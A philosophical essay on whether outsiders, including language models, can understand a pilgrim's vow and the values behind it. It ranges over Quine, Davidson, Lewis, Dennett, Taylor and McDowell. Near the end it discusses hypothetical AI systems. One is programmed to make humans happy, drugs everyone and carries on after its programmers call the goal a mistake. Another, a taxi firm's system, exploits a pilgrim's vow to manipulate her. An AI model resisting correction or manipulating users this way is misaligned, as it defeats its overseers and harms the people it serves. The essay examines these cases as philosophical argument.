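Researchers who study painful rituals tend to measure some things with devices and ask participants about others. PsyPost's *Extreme painful ritual appears to have a positive effect on psychophysiological well-being* describes a study in Mauritius that compared two groups of men, 19 who had their bodies pierced and 20 who did not. Portable monitors recorded their sleep, physical activity and bodily stress for weeks, but the researchers used surveys to assess psychological well-being.

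The same division applies to Ana. Her watch can show that she sets off at about seven each day, and that a flat stretch now takes her more effort than it did in the first week, unless heat or a fever is raising her heart rate. If her heart speeds up while she is standing still, the watch can show that something other than walking has aroused her. Records from several people might show a little more. Bulbulia and colleagues note that, in the earlier study at San Pedro, the walkers' heart rhythms matched those of onlookers they were close to but not those of strangers. If Ana's brother came to watch her arrive, comparing their heart rates might suggest that they were close, but not that she was walking because he had survived.

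Suppose her heart rate jumps at noon on the eleventh day, when her phone's location data shows her in a chapel. She might be praying, crying over a photograph on the altar that reminds her of her brother, or reacting to a message from her boss. Phone records could rule out the message, and a camera could show the tears, but neither would show whether she was grieving or giving thanks. Someone would have to ask her, preferably the same evening, since the fire-walkers' memories were already less accurate after two months.

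The devices can also show that her account is wrong. If she says she walked every step but her phone recorded her moving at sixty kilometres an hour for ten minutes, she was in a vehicle. Whether she broke her vow depends on what she promised, which the phone did not record. She might have promised to walk the whole way, or only to get there without giving up.

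## Whether complete knowledge of behaviour would settle what a person means

Ana's phone did not record what she promised, but a fuller record would include the words of her vow. Suppose an observer knows everything she has ever done and said, and everything she would do and say in any situation, including those she will never face. The observer in Mindermann and Armstrong's proof is in much the same position, and he still needs assumptions about people to work out what they value. Some philosophers go further and think that if all of Ana's behaviour leaves open what she means, there is no fact about which answer is right.

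### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language is completely unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past and someone calls out "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and finds that people agree to "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and not otherwise. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit stage, a brief slice of a rabbit's life, so "Gavagai" might apply to the stages instead.

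To find out whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit stage", the linguist could try pointing twice at one running rabbit and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that. The rabbit would be the same both times, but the stage would be different. The encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard van Orman* explains why the test fails. To ask the question, the linguist must already have translated the local word for "same". A rival who thinks that "gavagai" means "rabbit stage" can take the question to be whether this stage belongs to the same series as that one, so both linguists expect the answer yes.

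Quine's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn a language entirely from what they can observe of how others use it.
2. So a difference in meaning must make a difference to how speakers would respond to things that others can observe.
3. Two translations of a whole language can fit every such response and still disagree about what some sentences mean.
4. So nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong.

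The third premise goes beyond the rabbit example. Quine claims that we could swap a speaker's sentences around, pairing many of them with sentences that are not even loosely equivalent, without changing any of her dispositions to speak. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a later passage in which he writes that questions about sameness of meaning have "no determinate answer, known or unknown" beyond what those dispositions settle. He also gave an example from Japanese, whose speakers add a special word when they count animals. We can treat this word as part of the number, so that a phrase means "five oxen", or as part of the noun, so that the phrase means "five head of cattle". Quine thought that neither account was right or wrong.

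One objection to Quine is that every theory goes beyond its evidence. If two theories of the atom fit all our observations, we would not conclude that there are no facts about atoms. A follower of Quine can answer that rival theories of the atom disagree about the physical world, whereas rival translators could agree on every physical fact, including facts about speakers' brains, and still translate differently. This answer will persuade only those who already doubt that there are facts about meaning beyond the physical facts.

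The second premise is also hard to accept from a first-person point of view. Ana seems to know that she is thinking about rabbits and not about stages of their lives. Quine can reply that her sentence "I mean rabbits, not stages" could itself be retranslated. But many people will be surer that they know what they mean than that his second premise is true.

A more limited objection is that the two linguists disagree about a word but not about when the sentence is true, since "There's a rabbit" and "There's a rabbit stage" are true on exactly the same occasions. David Lewis accepts this kind of uncertainty in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), but says that nobody has given a convincing example of the deeper kind, in which whole sentences or beliefs are in doubt.

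A rival translation is harder to find for a word with many connections. A linguist in Ana's village might try translating the word for "vow" as "debt", "keep" as "repay" and "release" as "cancel". If the villagers agree that a cousin could pay Ana's debts but could not keep her vow for her, the translation needs an awkward exception, and it will need others. Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. Similarly, an interpretation of Ana as a debtor, a liar or a keen hiker is much less likely to fit her whole life, though this doesn't prove that only one interpretation could.

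### Charity towards a pilgrim

Davidson developed Quine's thought experiment into radical interpretation, in which an interpreter starts out knowing only which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that the interpreter can't learn what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what she believes, or the reverse.

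Davidson's solution is to hold belief constant while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly consistent. If she accepts a sentence when it rains and rejects it when it is dry, the sentence probably means that it is raining. Without the assumption, the sentence could equally mean that it is dry, with the speaker wrong about the weather every day. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson thought that interpretation was impossible without it.

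The principle of charity causes problems when the interpreter rejects the speaker's central beliefs. Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. An atheist who applied this crudely to Ana might translate "God saved my brother" as "my brother was lucky", and her vow as a resolution to take more exercise. He would misunderstand her completely, even though his translation would let him count more of her beliefs as true.

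A sensible interpreter can allow Ana to be wrong about God because she is right about so much else. Dennett makes this point with the Greek philosopher Democritus. He supposes that Democritus's physics was entirely false, but most of what Democritus believed was still true because it concerned things like where he lived and how to choose sandals. Similarly, the atheist can agree with Ana about boots, buses, hospitals and promises, use this agreement to learn her language, and then conclude that she has a false belief about who heard her promise.

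Someone might object that Ana's faith affects all her other beliefs, so that even a dry morning is a mercy to her. Dennett considers a similar objection about Democritus and answers that Democritus's everyday beliefs would hardly have changed if he had given up his theory. That answer works for Ana's belief that the hostel is on the left, but less well for her belief about what she is doing on the road. If she lost her faith, she could still find the hostel, but the walk might no longer make sense to her. An interpreter who agrees with her about ordinary things may therefore understand her words without fully understanding what the walk means to her.

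Lewis proposes a more generous kind of charity. The interpreter should attribute to the speaker the mistakes he would have made with her evidence and upbringing. He should look for a single way of learning from experience that would have led him to his beliefs and her to hers, given their different lives. He should also look for basic values they share and explain their different desires by their different beliefs. An atheist can understand much of Ana's vow this way, because he shares her view that people should thank those who help them, and she believes that God helped her.

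This is harder if she reveres vows for their own sake and the interpreter does not. Lewis allows for such cases, because he thinks training can change a person's basic values as well as her beliefs. One of his examples is learning to like raw eel. The interpreter can record her reverence for vows, but he can't derive it from anything he values himself, so he has to rely more on what she says and does.

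### Starting from the physical facts

Lewis's own problem starts from different evidence. He imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his movements, the particles in his brain, his whole history and what he would do if circumstances were different. The observer must work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wants to know how the physical facts determine these mental facts, not how anyone could work them out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ mentally.

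The connection comes from six principles that he takes from common sense. One is charity, and another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for how his body moves. When Karl's fingers push a pen across a cheque, we look for something he wants that signing it would achieve. A third principle connects his words with his attitudes. If a word means that a lion is present, Karl should generally want to avoid saying it unless there is one, and should expect the same of other speakers. The other three require that his language follow rules that someone could state in full, that he normally be disposed to say what he believes, and that his beliefs be the same whether we express them in his language or ours.

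Lewis prefers to work out Karl's attitudes first and his meanings afterwards, treating speech at the first stage as just more behaviour. Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker accepts. Lewis's observer would start with Ana's upbringing, her brother's illness and her walking on despite her knee, and turn to the word "vow" only when he had some idea of what she wants. Lewis later decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) he says that we should consider Karl together with others of his kind.

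Lewis accepts that these principles may not leave only one correct interpretation when none satisfies all of them perfectly. For a compulsive thief with confused desires, for example, several compromises might be equally good. But he refuses to accept that two very different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had overlooked a principle. He calls this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument. Quine could say that Lewis has simply promised to add principles until only one interpretation is left.

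### Patterns and the people who look for them

Dennett's account starts from the way we predict one another. We treat something as a rational agent, which he calls taking the intentional stance towards it. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, someone might overhear a woman on the telephone asking her husband to buy wine because he is bringing his boss to dinner. The listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The same prediction from physics alone would take an enormous calculation.

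For Dennett, "all there is to being a true believer" is being reliably predictable in this way. A person believes whatever the most predictive interpretation of her behaviour attributes to her. If that interpretation includes the belief that God heard her, then Ana really believes it, and there is no further fact about whether she does.

This seems to make her beliefs depend on who is watching. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict our behaviour particle by particle and would have no use for talk of beliefs. Dennett answers that the Martians would have missed something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. The Martians could predict each movement without noticing what the movements have in common.

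*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a test for whether a pattern is real. To describe a grid of 900 black and white dots, we could list the colour of every dot. If the dots form stripes, we could instead describe the stripes and list the exceptions. Dennett says the grid contains a real pattern if some description of it is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever finds that description. Similarly, "she is keeping a vow" summarises much of what Ana does on thirty days, and would do so even if nobody had thought of it.

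Observers do not create the patterns, but Dennett thinks they sometimes have a choice between interpretations. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently. Each predicts her behaviour well over the long run and dismisses his failures as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thinks that even if Brown is right, Jones's interpretation might be as good overall. There would then be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs, and the choice between them would be up to the observer. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but that comparison doesn't fit this case, because the two scales describe the same temperatures while Brown and Jones make conflicting predictions.

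The objection therefore has some force against Dennett. If two summaries of Ana's life were equally good, her belief that God heard her might appear in one and not in the other, and an observer could choose whichever was more convenient. Even an observer who knew everything Ella will do would face this difficulty, because each summary would still leave something out and her behaviour alone might not show which omissions matter. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, on which a system clearly has a pattern only if a short computer program could do the interpreting. This would exclude far-fetched interpretations, but two short programs might still interpret the same system differently. Dennett thinks that radically different and equally good interpretations of a human being are possible in theory, but that the possibility is negligible in practice.

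### Taylor's objection

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), begins with the person's own understanding. He asks whether the human sciences could rest on brute data, meaning data that nobody can dispute by offering a different reading. The rules of a meeting seem to settle that a raised hand is a vote, but the voter may also be saving her party's honour or defending free speech, and these descriptions often explain the vote.

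Taylor's argument that brute data are not enough has four steps:

1. What an action is depends partly on what the situation means to the person acting.
2. What it means to her depends partly on how she interprets it.
3. We can identify her interpretation only by interpreting what she says and does.
4. So we can't read off what she is doing from data that are free of interpretation.

Taylor supports the second step by describing how people come to understand their emotions. Someone who learns a richer vocabulary for feelings, perhaps from a good novel, may feel differently as well as describe her feelings better. Ana might begin her walk thinking of it as a payment. If an older pilgrim persuades her that it is a gift, she may stop resenting the pain, and the walk will have become a somewhat different act. Taylor accepts that people can deceive themselves and that others can correct them. But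 if Ana accepts a correction, it may change the feeling or act it was meant to describe.

The third step depends on how we explain such concepts in terms of one another. We understand shame through shameful situations and the wish to hide, but hiding in shame is different from hiding from a gunman, and we have to mention shame again to explain the difference. A person who doesn't see that difference can't learn it from a list of movements.

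A social scientist might try to avoid interpretation by giving people questionnaires and treating their ticks as brute data. Taylor replies that whoever chose the statements relied on an interpretation to do so. The social scientist can answer that a correlation between ticks and votes is reliable however the statements were chosen. Taylor also objects that some meanings belong to shared practices and not to individual opinions. Nobody can break off negotiations in a society without a practice of negotiating. Nor could Ana make a vow if her society had no practice of making vows, however strongly she felt about her brother.

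In the strongest reply, a naturalist accepts nearly all of this. If Ana stops seeing her walk as a payment and starts seeing it as a gift, the change affects what she says and does, so a complete record will reflect it. The record can also cover the rest of her village, including its practice of making vows. A circle of concepts isn't fatal either. Physicists explain force and mass partly in terms of each other and still measure both, because they can test the whole theory. Most importantly, Lewis separates what determines a person's beliefs from how we could find them out. He even allows that physical facts might determine all her beliefs without our being able to state them in the language of physics. Taylor's argument concerns what we can read off from data, and it does not show that two people could be alike in every physical respect and yet be doing different things.

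This reply succeeds as a defence of Lewis, but it means giving up the hope of interpreting people from neutral data. Under Lewis's principles, the observer must work out what Ana would have good reason to do, which requires a view about good reasons. The clerk and the nun could both apply the principles honestly and disagree about her. This doesn't trouble Lewis, who asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. Taylor would say the disagreement proves his point, since the clerk and the nun can only try to persuade each other by offering more interpretation.

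### Love and fear

Two women, Clara and Inés, make the same vow, walk the same road and give the same answers to every question, but Clara keeps her vow out of love for God and Inés out of fear of him.

The case is easy to describe if the two are alike only in what they have actually done and said. Perhaps nobody has ever told either of them that God doesn't punish people for breaking vows. If a priest they both trusted said so, Inés might go home and the other might not. An observer who knew what each would do could already tell them apart.

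For the case to be hard, Inés and Clara must be alike in everything they would do and say in any circumstances. Both would walk on after the priest's reassurance and show equal relief. It is then difficult to say what Inés's fear consists in. If Quine is right, nothing could make their identical words differ in meaning. Davidson's interpreter has the same evidence about both women and must interpret them alike. Dennett would say that if "love" and "fear" summarise Inés's life equally well, the same is true of Clara's.

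Perhaps Inés is hiding her fear. Martin Stokhof, in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, observes that we can catch a habitual liar because his actions eventually conflict with his words, but that we could never catch one who kept the two completely separate. Inés would have to be the second kind of liar, and her actions would have to conceal her fear in every possible situation.

Taylor's account makes it hard to maintain that the women differ, though he might seem to support that view. He thinks love gets its meaning from its place among ideas such as gifts and betrayal, and fear from its place among ideas such as punishment and escape. If the women would draw the same distinctions in every situation, they seem to interpret themselves in the same way. He could say that Inés privately sees her walk differently, but he treats a person's interpretation of herself as part of the stream of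 her actions, and here it would make no difference to what she does.

The case makes better sense if each woman both loves and fears God, and either motive would be enough, as Ana's vow and her month away from work might each be. Clara walks out of love, but if that failed, her fear would keep her going. For Inés it is the other way round. Each says truthfully that she feels both and can't tell which keeps her walking. Similarly, if a lamp is connected to both the mains and a backup generator, we can't tell from its light which supply it is using, but we could find out by looking at the wiring.

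On Davidson's theory of action, Clara and Inés would then have different motivating reasons, because different reasons cause them to walk. Complete knowledge of their behaviour would not reveal this difference. Lewis's observer also knows what happens inside them, so he might find it if love and fear correspond to separate processes in the brain. Dennett thought some of the patterns we see in people's behaviour probably have counterparts in their brains, but he denied that they must. If love and fear have no separate counterparts, the comparison with the lamp fails, and there may be no fact about whether love or fear is moving Clara.

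By stipulation, the women would answer any further question alike, but their upbringing or brain activity might still distinguish them. Their upbringing could differ even if they had always behaved alike. If Inés's teachers threatened her with hell and Clara's did not, Lewis's version of charity gives an observer more reason to attribute fear to Inés, though not enough to conclude that fear moves her now. Their brain activity as they walk could also differ. If the women matched in both respects, and in every other physical respect, Lewis would say that they had the same motives. Someone who disagreed would have to hold that physically identical people can differ in mind, perhaps in what they privately feel.

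## Whether one must share a value to understand it

Lewis's interpreter looks for basic values he shares with Ana, and explains her other desires by her beliefs. If he doesn't value vows and finds no shared value behind hers, he may wonder whether he can understand her at all. German historians and sociologists had debated this problem since the nineteenth century. They used the word *Verstehen*, or understanding, for making sense of people's actions through what those actions mean to the people who take them.

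### Luther's letters and Caesar's decisions

Dilthey wrote that we explain nature but understand mental life. A geologist explains a rockfall by laws that apply to any rock, while a historian reading a letter works back from the words to the experience they express and tries to relive it. Dilthey didn't think the historian had to have had a similar experience. He admitted that he and most of his contemporaries had little capacity for religious experience, but said that when he read Martin Luther's letters, along with reports and council records from the time, he could relive a religious struggle more violent than anything in modern life.

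The sociologist Max Weber thought that imagining oneself in another person's place is a great help in understanding them, but that an interpretation can be sound without it. In *Definition of Sociology*, he repeats the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". For example, someone who could never feel a murderous rage can still work out how it affected a man's choice of weapon.

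Weber is less optimistic about people's ultimate values. The more they differ from our own, the harder he thinks it is to imagine holding them. For example, people who aren't susceptible to religious and charitable values struggle to understand unusual acts of religious and charitable zeal, and people who reject the rights of man struggle to understand the fanaticism of some who champion them. If we can't imagine holding a value, we may still grasp it intellectually. If we can't do that either, we have to accept it as a given fact and make sense of what follows from it. The hostel clerk can at least treat Ana's reverence for vows as a fact about her, like her height, and use it to understand why she bought a knee brace and turned down the bus.

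Weber held that a correct interpretation must connect an action to its motive in a way that makes sense, and that events must bear it out. A regularity that makes no sense remains an incomprehensible statistic, however precisely we can calculate it, and he might have said this of Centaur's forecasts from bare sequences of keys. But an interpretation that nobody has checked is only a plausible hypothesis, because people hide their motives even from themselves and similar actions can have opposite motives.

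In 1948, the American sociologist Theodore Abel objected to Verstehen mainly because its conclusions need checking. In one of his examples, a man gets up from his desk on a cold day, chops some wood and lights a fire, and we conclude at once that he felt cold. According to Abel, we do this by imagining the cold and the comfort of a fire, then connecting them with a rule we know from our own lives, that people who feel cold look for warmth. This shows that the man could have lit the fire to get warm, but not that he did. Verstehen therefore suggests hypotheses, which other evidence has to confirm. Abel added that it doesn't increase our knowledge, because it only applies rules we have already learned from experience.

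That last claim seems too pessimistic, because people can learn such rules from others, as Dilthey did from Luther's letters. And if Verstehen only supplies hypotheses, it doesn't matter much where they come from. A language model that has learned from thousands of pilgrims' diaries might supply them as well as a nun. But Abel underestimates how much understanding it takes to test a hypothesis. When Ana goes back to walk the two kilometres that a farmer drove her, only someone who knows what keeping a vow involves can see this as evidence that she is keeping one.

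### The poison oracle

An observer can also misunderstand a practice by holding it to the wrong standard. Philosophers often discuss this using the Azande of central Africa, whose beliefs about witchcraft the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described in 1937. To find out whether a neighbour had harmed him, a Zande man would give a fowl a ritually prepared poison and ask the poison the question, specifying whether the fowl's death would mean yes or no. He then had to confirm the answer with a second fowl, whose death would mean the opposite. Evans-Pritchard thought that the Azande reasoned logically from premises that did not agree with reality.

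The British philosopher Peter Winch criticised this account in "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964). He rejects the idea that only scientific notions agree with reality, because it makes science the standard for every other practice. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) suggests that Winch's objection wasn't simply that Evans-Pritchard disagreed with the Azande. Winch himself says that we cannot possibly share their beliefs.

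Winch argues that we learn what "real" means in a practice from how people use the word there. In the Bible, God rebukes Job for losing sight of God's reality, but no experiment could correct Job's mistake. Winch agrees that God's reality doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, but he holds that we can see what it amounts to only from the religious tradition in which people speak of God. Science also has to be understood from within in one respect. An untrained visitor can watch a physics experiment and be unable to report the result, because he doesn't know the terms in which it bears on the hypothesis.

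Zande beliefs seem contradictory. The Azande think that witches inherit a bodily substance, so if one person is proven to be a witch, a whole line of relatives should be witches too, yet the Azande don't draw this conclusion. Lukes, in *Synopsis of Winch*, quotes Winch's answer that a European who presses them to draw it is the one who misunderstands, because they aren't offering a scientific theory. Winch suggested that their rites might "express an attitude to contingencies" and help people live with misfortune and resentment. By the same reasoning, someone who used hospital statistics to test whether vows save lives would have mistaken Ana's vow for a medical treatment.

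Ana might not agree, since she made her vow conditional on her brother's recovery and may well think that God healed him because she asked. Zande farmers, too, presumably want their crops to grow. Someone who interprets such beliefs as attitudes makes them easier for a modern reader to respect, but may be replacing what people believe with something he finds more acceptable.

Critics also worry that this approach protects religion from criticism. *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion* draws on Winch and uses the sociologist Wes Sharrock's method to look for logical errors in the biologist Richard Dawkins's critique of religion. H. O. Mounce, whose paper is also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, came to doubt the argument that outsiders can't criticise religion because it is a separate "language game" with its own standards of reason. Winch insisted that people must be able to check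 their beliefs against some independent reality, and he didn't think everything people do in the name of magic is rational. But he gives an outsider little help in arguing with someone who trusts the oracle.

In *Wittgensteinian Fideism*, the philosopher Kai Nielsen grants that a person with no experience of religion won't understand it deeply. But he thinks someone who does understand it can still conclude that it is confused. A lapsed priest seems to be a clear example, since he knows what a vow to God demands but no longer believes in God.

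Winch asks the anthropologist to extend his own idea of what makes sense until it has room for Zande magic. This doesn't require him to convert either. Winch thinks birth, death and sexual relations give the anthropologist a starting point, because they shape how people in any society make sense of their lives. If the clerk has ever feared for his own brother's life, he too has a starting point for understanding Ana.

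### Whether believers and sceptics share a concept

MacIntyre's *Is Understanding Religion Compatible with Believing?* (1964) starts from a puzzle about arguments between believers and sceptics. To disagree about God, they must understand each other. But two people normally share a concept only if they agree on some of the main cases where it applies. If they disagreed every time they applied it, it would be hard to say what they shared. So a sceptic who rejects everything a believer says about God seems unable to understand her, or even to contradict her.

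An atheist and Ana can agree about more than the puzzle suggests, however. Both can say that a bus ride would break a promise to walk, that paying a student to go in her place would not keep it, and that a God who heard the promise would expect her to keep it. They disagree about whether such a God exists. Similarly, most of us know how to use the word "witch" without thinking it applies to anyone.

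MacIntyre concluded that, in the modern world, understanding Christianity is incompatible with believing it. He thought that Christian concepts had made sense within a form of social life that no longer exists, and that modern believers still use them. On this view, a sceptic who recognises this change understands Christianity better than they do.

In *It is compatible!*, Clarke (1964) replies that MacIntyre's argument rests on an analogy with premises he hasn't fully stated, and that it partly clarifies and partly obscures the issue. Winch thought MacIntyre was too quick to call unfamiliar practices incoherent. MacIntyre had discussed Aboriginal Australians who carried a stick or stone as if it held their soul and who, if they lost it, anointed themselves as they would anoint the dead. Winch compared them to a lover who loses a locket containing his beloved's hair and asks her to forgive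 him.

Even if MacIntyre is right about the history, the concepts may still make sense now. Today's pilgrims may have given vows a place in modern life. A historian could know far more than Ana about where such vows came from and still know less about what her vow requires of her.

### McDowell's argument

Ana's neighbours might call her devout. The word describes how she lives and praises her for it. Philosophers use the term "thick concept" for a concept that both describes and evaluates. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985 for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage, borrowing from Geertz's "thick description".

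John McDowell had already used such concepts in 1981 to argue against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes instead of stating facts. Some non-cognitivists split a concept like "devout" into a neutral description and an attitude of approval. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, sets out McDowell's argument in premises. Applied to "devout", the part that concerns outsiders runs roughly as follows:

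1. If we can split "devout" into a neutral description and an attitude, the description alone settles which people the word applies to.
2. An outsider could then learn the description and apply the word correctly to new people, without trying to see why anyone admires the devout.
3. But the people it applies to may have nothing in common that such an outsider could detect.
4. So he could not reliably apply the word to new people, and we can't split the concept in this way.

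For example, one woman in Ana's village never misses Mass. Another misses it every week to nurse a neighbour, and a third stays away in protest at a priest who steals from the poor box. The villagers call all three devout, but not the man who attends every service to be seen by his customers. An outsider who judged devotion by church attendance would be wrong about three of the four.

McDowell accepts that someone can learn the word without sharing the villagers' admiration. His outsider fails because he doesn't even try to make sense of that admiration. On his account, an observer must therefore consider what the villagers see in devotion, but need not become devout.

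The British philosopher R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, thought that even a hard-bitten man without any sympathy could predict whom other people would call kind. If he could recognise the qualities they call kind, he could expect them to use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" already has a neutral descriptive sense, which is the point in dispute. The village example shows why this matters, because the woman who boycotts Mass is more like an atheist than like the woman who never misses it in most respects that an outsider would notice.

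Simon Blackburn defends non-cognitivism differently. According to Blomberg, he denies that a genuine concept has to pick out a kind of thing that natural science could recognise. Funny remarks, for example, have no physical feature in common. We group them by how they amuse us, yet we can still argue about whether a joke is funny. If "devout" works this way, non-cognitivists can accept that the things it covers look unrelated to an outsider. This may save their theory, but it doesn't help the outsider, who would need either to share the villagers' reactions or to know people who have them very well.

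Blomberg finds McDowell's argument weak, partly because it relies on a disputable intuition about what the outsider could learn. McDowell also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. On one reading, past uses of a word never settle how people must use it next. But that would apply as much to "red" as to "devout", so it can't show that outsiders have special trouble with thick concepts.

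The third premise also has demanding consequences. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that philosophers who accept this sort of view are committed to a radical holism, on which a feature's significance depends on the other features present. Staying away from Mass usually counts against someone's devotion, but in the protester's case it counts in her favour. Yet villagers learn the word as children from a limited number of examples, so whatever guides their use of it must be learnable.

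Williams's observer is more capable than McDowell's outsider. He can follow how people use a thick concept, predict what they will say about new cases, and even join in their discussions, without making the concept his own. An anthropologist, for example, might know exactly which foods her hosts would consider polluting and still be willing to eat them herself. But Williams thought the observer must imaginatively grasp the point of evaluating things this way, and couldn't just learn the concept as an odd method of sorting neutral facts.

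People like the anthropologist are good evidence that someone can understand a value without sharing it. They are weaker evidence that an observer with no values at all could understand one, because the anthropologist can draw on her own disgust at other things, and the secular doctor who understands Ana has made promises himself.

### What a language model could show

The third premise is about what an outsider could detect. Philosophers have mostly had to assess it by imagination, but language models may make part of it testable. Most philosophers accept that two people can't differ in devotion if they are alike in every other respect, including their thoughts. So in principle some rule connects the neutral facts with the word "devotion", though it may be too long for anyone to state. A model with billions of adjustable numbers is not limited to short rules, so it might find a pattern where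 a person sees none.

But a language model isn't much like McDowell's outsider, because it learns to apply "devout" to new cases from sentences by people who admire the devout, mock them, or argue about whether the protester is one of them. Keeping track of what the speakers care about helps to predict how such an argument continues. If the model succeeds, it may have found a pattern that doesn't depend on the villagers' outlook, or it may have learned something of that outlook from their words.

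Recent research on models and morality mostly bears on this question indirectly. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked eight models to arrange 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions. Several models sorted them into positive and negative, while others separated inner character from external justice, or what is permissible from what is obligatory. In ranking moral concerns, the models tended to put preventing harm and treating people fairly above loyalty, authority and purity, which the models said depended more on particular groups and traditions. These answers show how models organise moral vocabulary, but someone can sort words neatly and still apply them badly. *CLASH* (2025) comes closer to what Williams's observer does, because it evaluates how models judge high-stakes dilemmas from several perspectives. But judging a dilemma is different from extending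 a community's own word to cases the community has not yet discussed.

A more direct test could use a word that only a small group uses. Suppose the nuns of a convent call a sister "recollected" if she keeps her mind on God whatever she is doing. They read 2,000 short stories about sisters and decide which sisters deserve the word. One model learns from the stories and verdicts, with all praise, blame and explanation removed. Another also learns from the nuns' discussions of their verdicts. Both models then judge 200 new stories where the usual signs are misleading. For example, a silent sister may be brooding over an insult, or a sister may be praying while she jokes over the washing-up.

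If only the model with the discussions did well, this would support McDowell and Williams, because the nuns' reasons would have added something the verdicts lacked. If the model with only the verdicts agreed with the nuns as often as they agreed with one another, the third premise would probably be false for this word. But the verdict-only model would have to start without knowledge of what people value. Ordinary language models have already learned from a great deal of praise and blame, perhaps including the writings of nuns. It would be hard to train a model on neutral text alone, since even "he finally paid his debt" contains a hint of judgement.

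Success would also leave open whether a model understands why the nuns care about being recollected. It might predict their verdicts as Hare's hard-bitten man predicts who will count as kind. The difference could matter when people extend a word to new cases. Suppose people call a farmer cruel for beating his horse but not for keeping hens in tiny cages. Campaigners then argue that the word applies to both, and many people come to agree. A perfect predictor of the old usage would have classed the cages as not cruel. Someone who understood why people condemned the beating might have recognized that the campaigners had a good argument before it became popular. A model could be tested on such changes if its training text ended before they began.

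### Knowing a value without pursuing it

If understanding a value required sharing it, an AI system that fully understood human values would also have them, and people would have less reason to fear it. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2013 that an AI could understand human values without sharing them. He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who thought that a machine too stupid to distinguish human happiness from a permanent drug-induced high would also be too stupid to be dangerous.

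Bensinger accepted that a highly intelligent machine would know the difference. But that knowledge would be part of its beliefs about the world, while its goals would determine what it tried to achieve. Its programmers would have to set those goals before it was intelligent enough to help. Telling it to adopt the right goals later wouldn't solve the problem, because they would first have to specify "right" in a way that the early system would follow correctly.

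A contributor to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion, attributes a similar view to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an AI system programmed to make humans happy might put everyone on a drug. It would understand people's protests and know that its programmers now considered the goal a mistake, but it would carry on because they had not programmed it to want what the programmers wanted.

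Loosemore thought it incoherent to suppose that such an intelligent system would carry on regardless. But people who use contraception do something similar. They may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet feel no obligation to have any.

Other critics replied that Bensinger's argument assumes a goal that programmers write by hand, which language models don't have. Developers train these models on human writing, then train them further to give responses people approve of. This training could give a model both knowledge of a value and some tendency to act on it. Bensinger's argument therefore shows that a system could know what people value without pursuing it, but not that this will be true of every system.

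Some people already understand values they don't share. A man who sells fake relics outside a shrine has to know what pilgrims revere and what would make them suspicious. He must also be able to tell which new objects they would accept as holy, or he would soon go out of business. A taxi firm's AI system could treat Ana, a pilgrim who has vowed to walk to the shrine, in the same way. It might infer from her pace that her knee is failing and learn about the vow from her messages. It would then know enough to choose the excuse she would find hardest to refuse, and tell her that God surely allows the injured to ride the last stage.

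## Whether understanding faith requires having felt it

When Ana's heart rate jumped in the chapel on the eleventh day, she may have felt that God was beside her. If she wrote to her brother about it that evening, the taxi firm's system could read the message and learn to send its offers when no chapel was near. Many people would say that it still had no idea what she had felt, and so didn't fully understand her faith. Their argument has four steps:

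1. Part of what faith gives a person is a felt experience, such as a sense that God is present.
2. Some facts about an experience are available only to someone who has had it, or one much like it.
3. A system without experience has had neither.
4. So such a system misses some facts about faith.

The argument is about feeling, which is different from sharing a value. A nun could revere vows as Ana does without ever having felt God near her. The argument also doesn't claim that faith is a feeling. On Buchak's account, and on Howard-Snyder and McKaughan's, someone could have faith while feeling nothing. Mother Teresa's letters, published in 2007, describe decades of work among the poor with almost no sense of God's presence. Perseverance like hers can't depend on feeling God's presence at the time, though it might depend on remembering it.

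### Bats, tomatoes and vampires

The claim that some facts can be known only by those with the right experience owes much to Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find their way by sonar. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells us what it would be like for us to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel thought that people who are enough alike can take up one another's point of view, and that this gets harder as the differences grow. An atheist who has felt gratitude or awe may be enough like Ana to understand a good deal about her faith.

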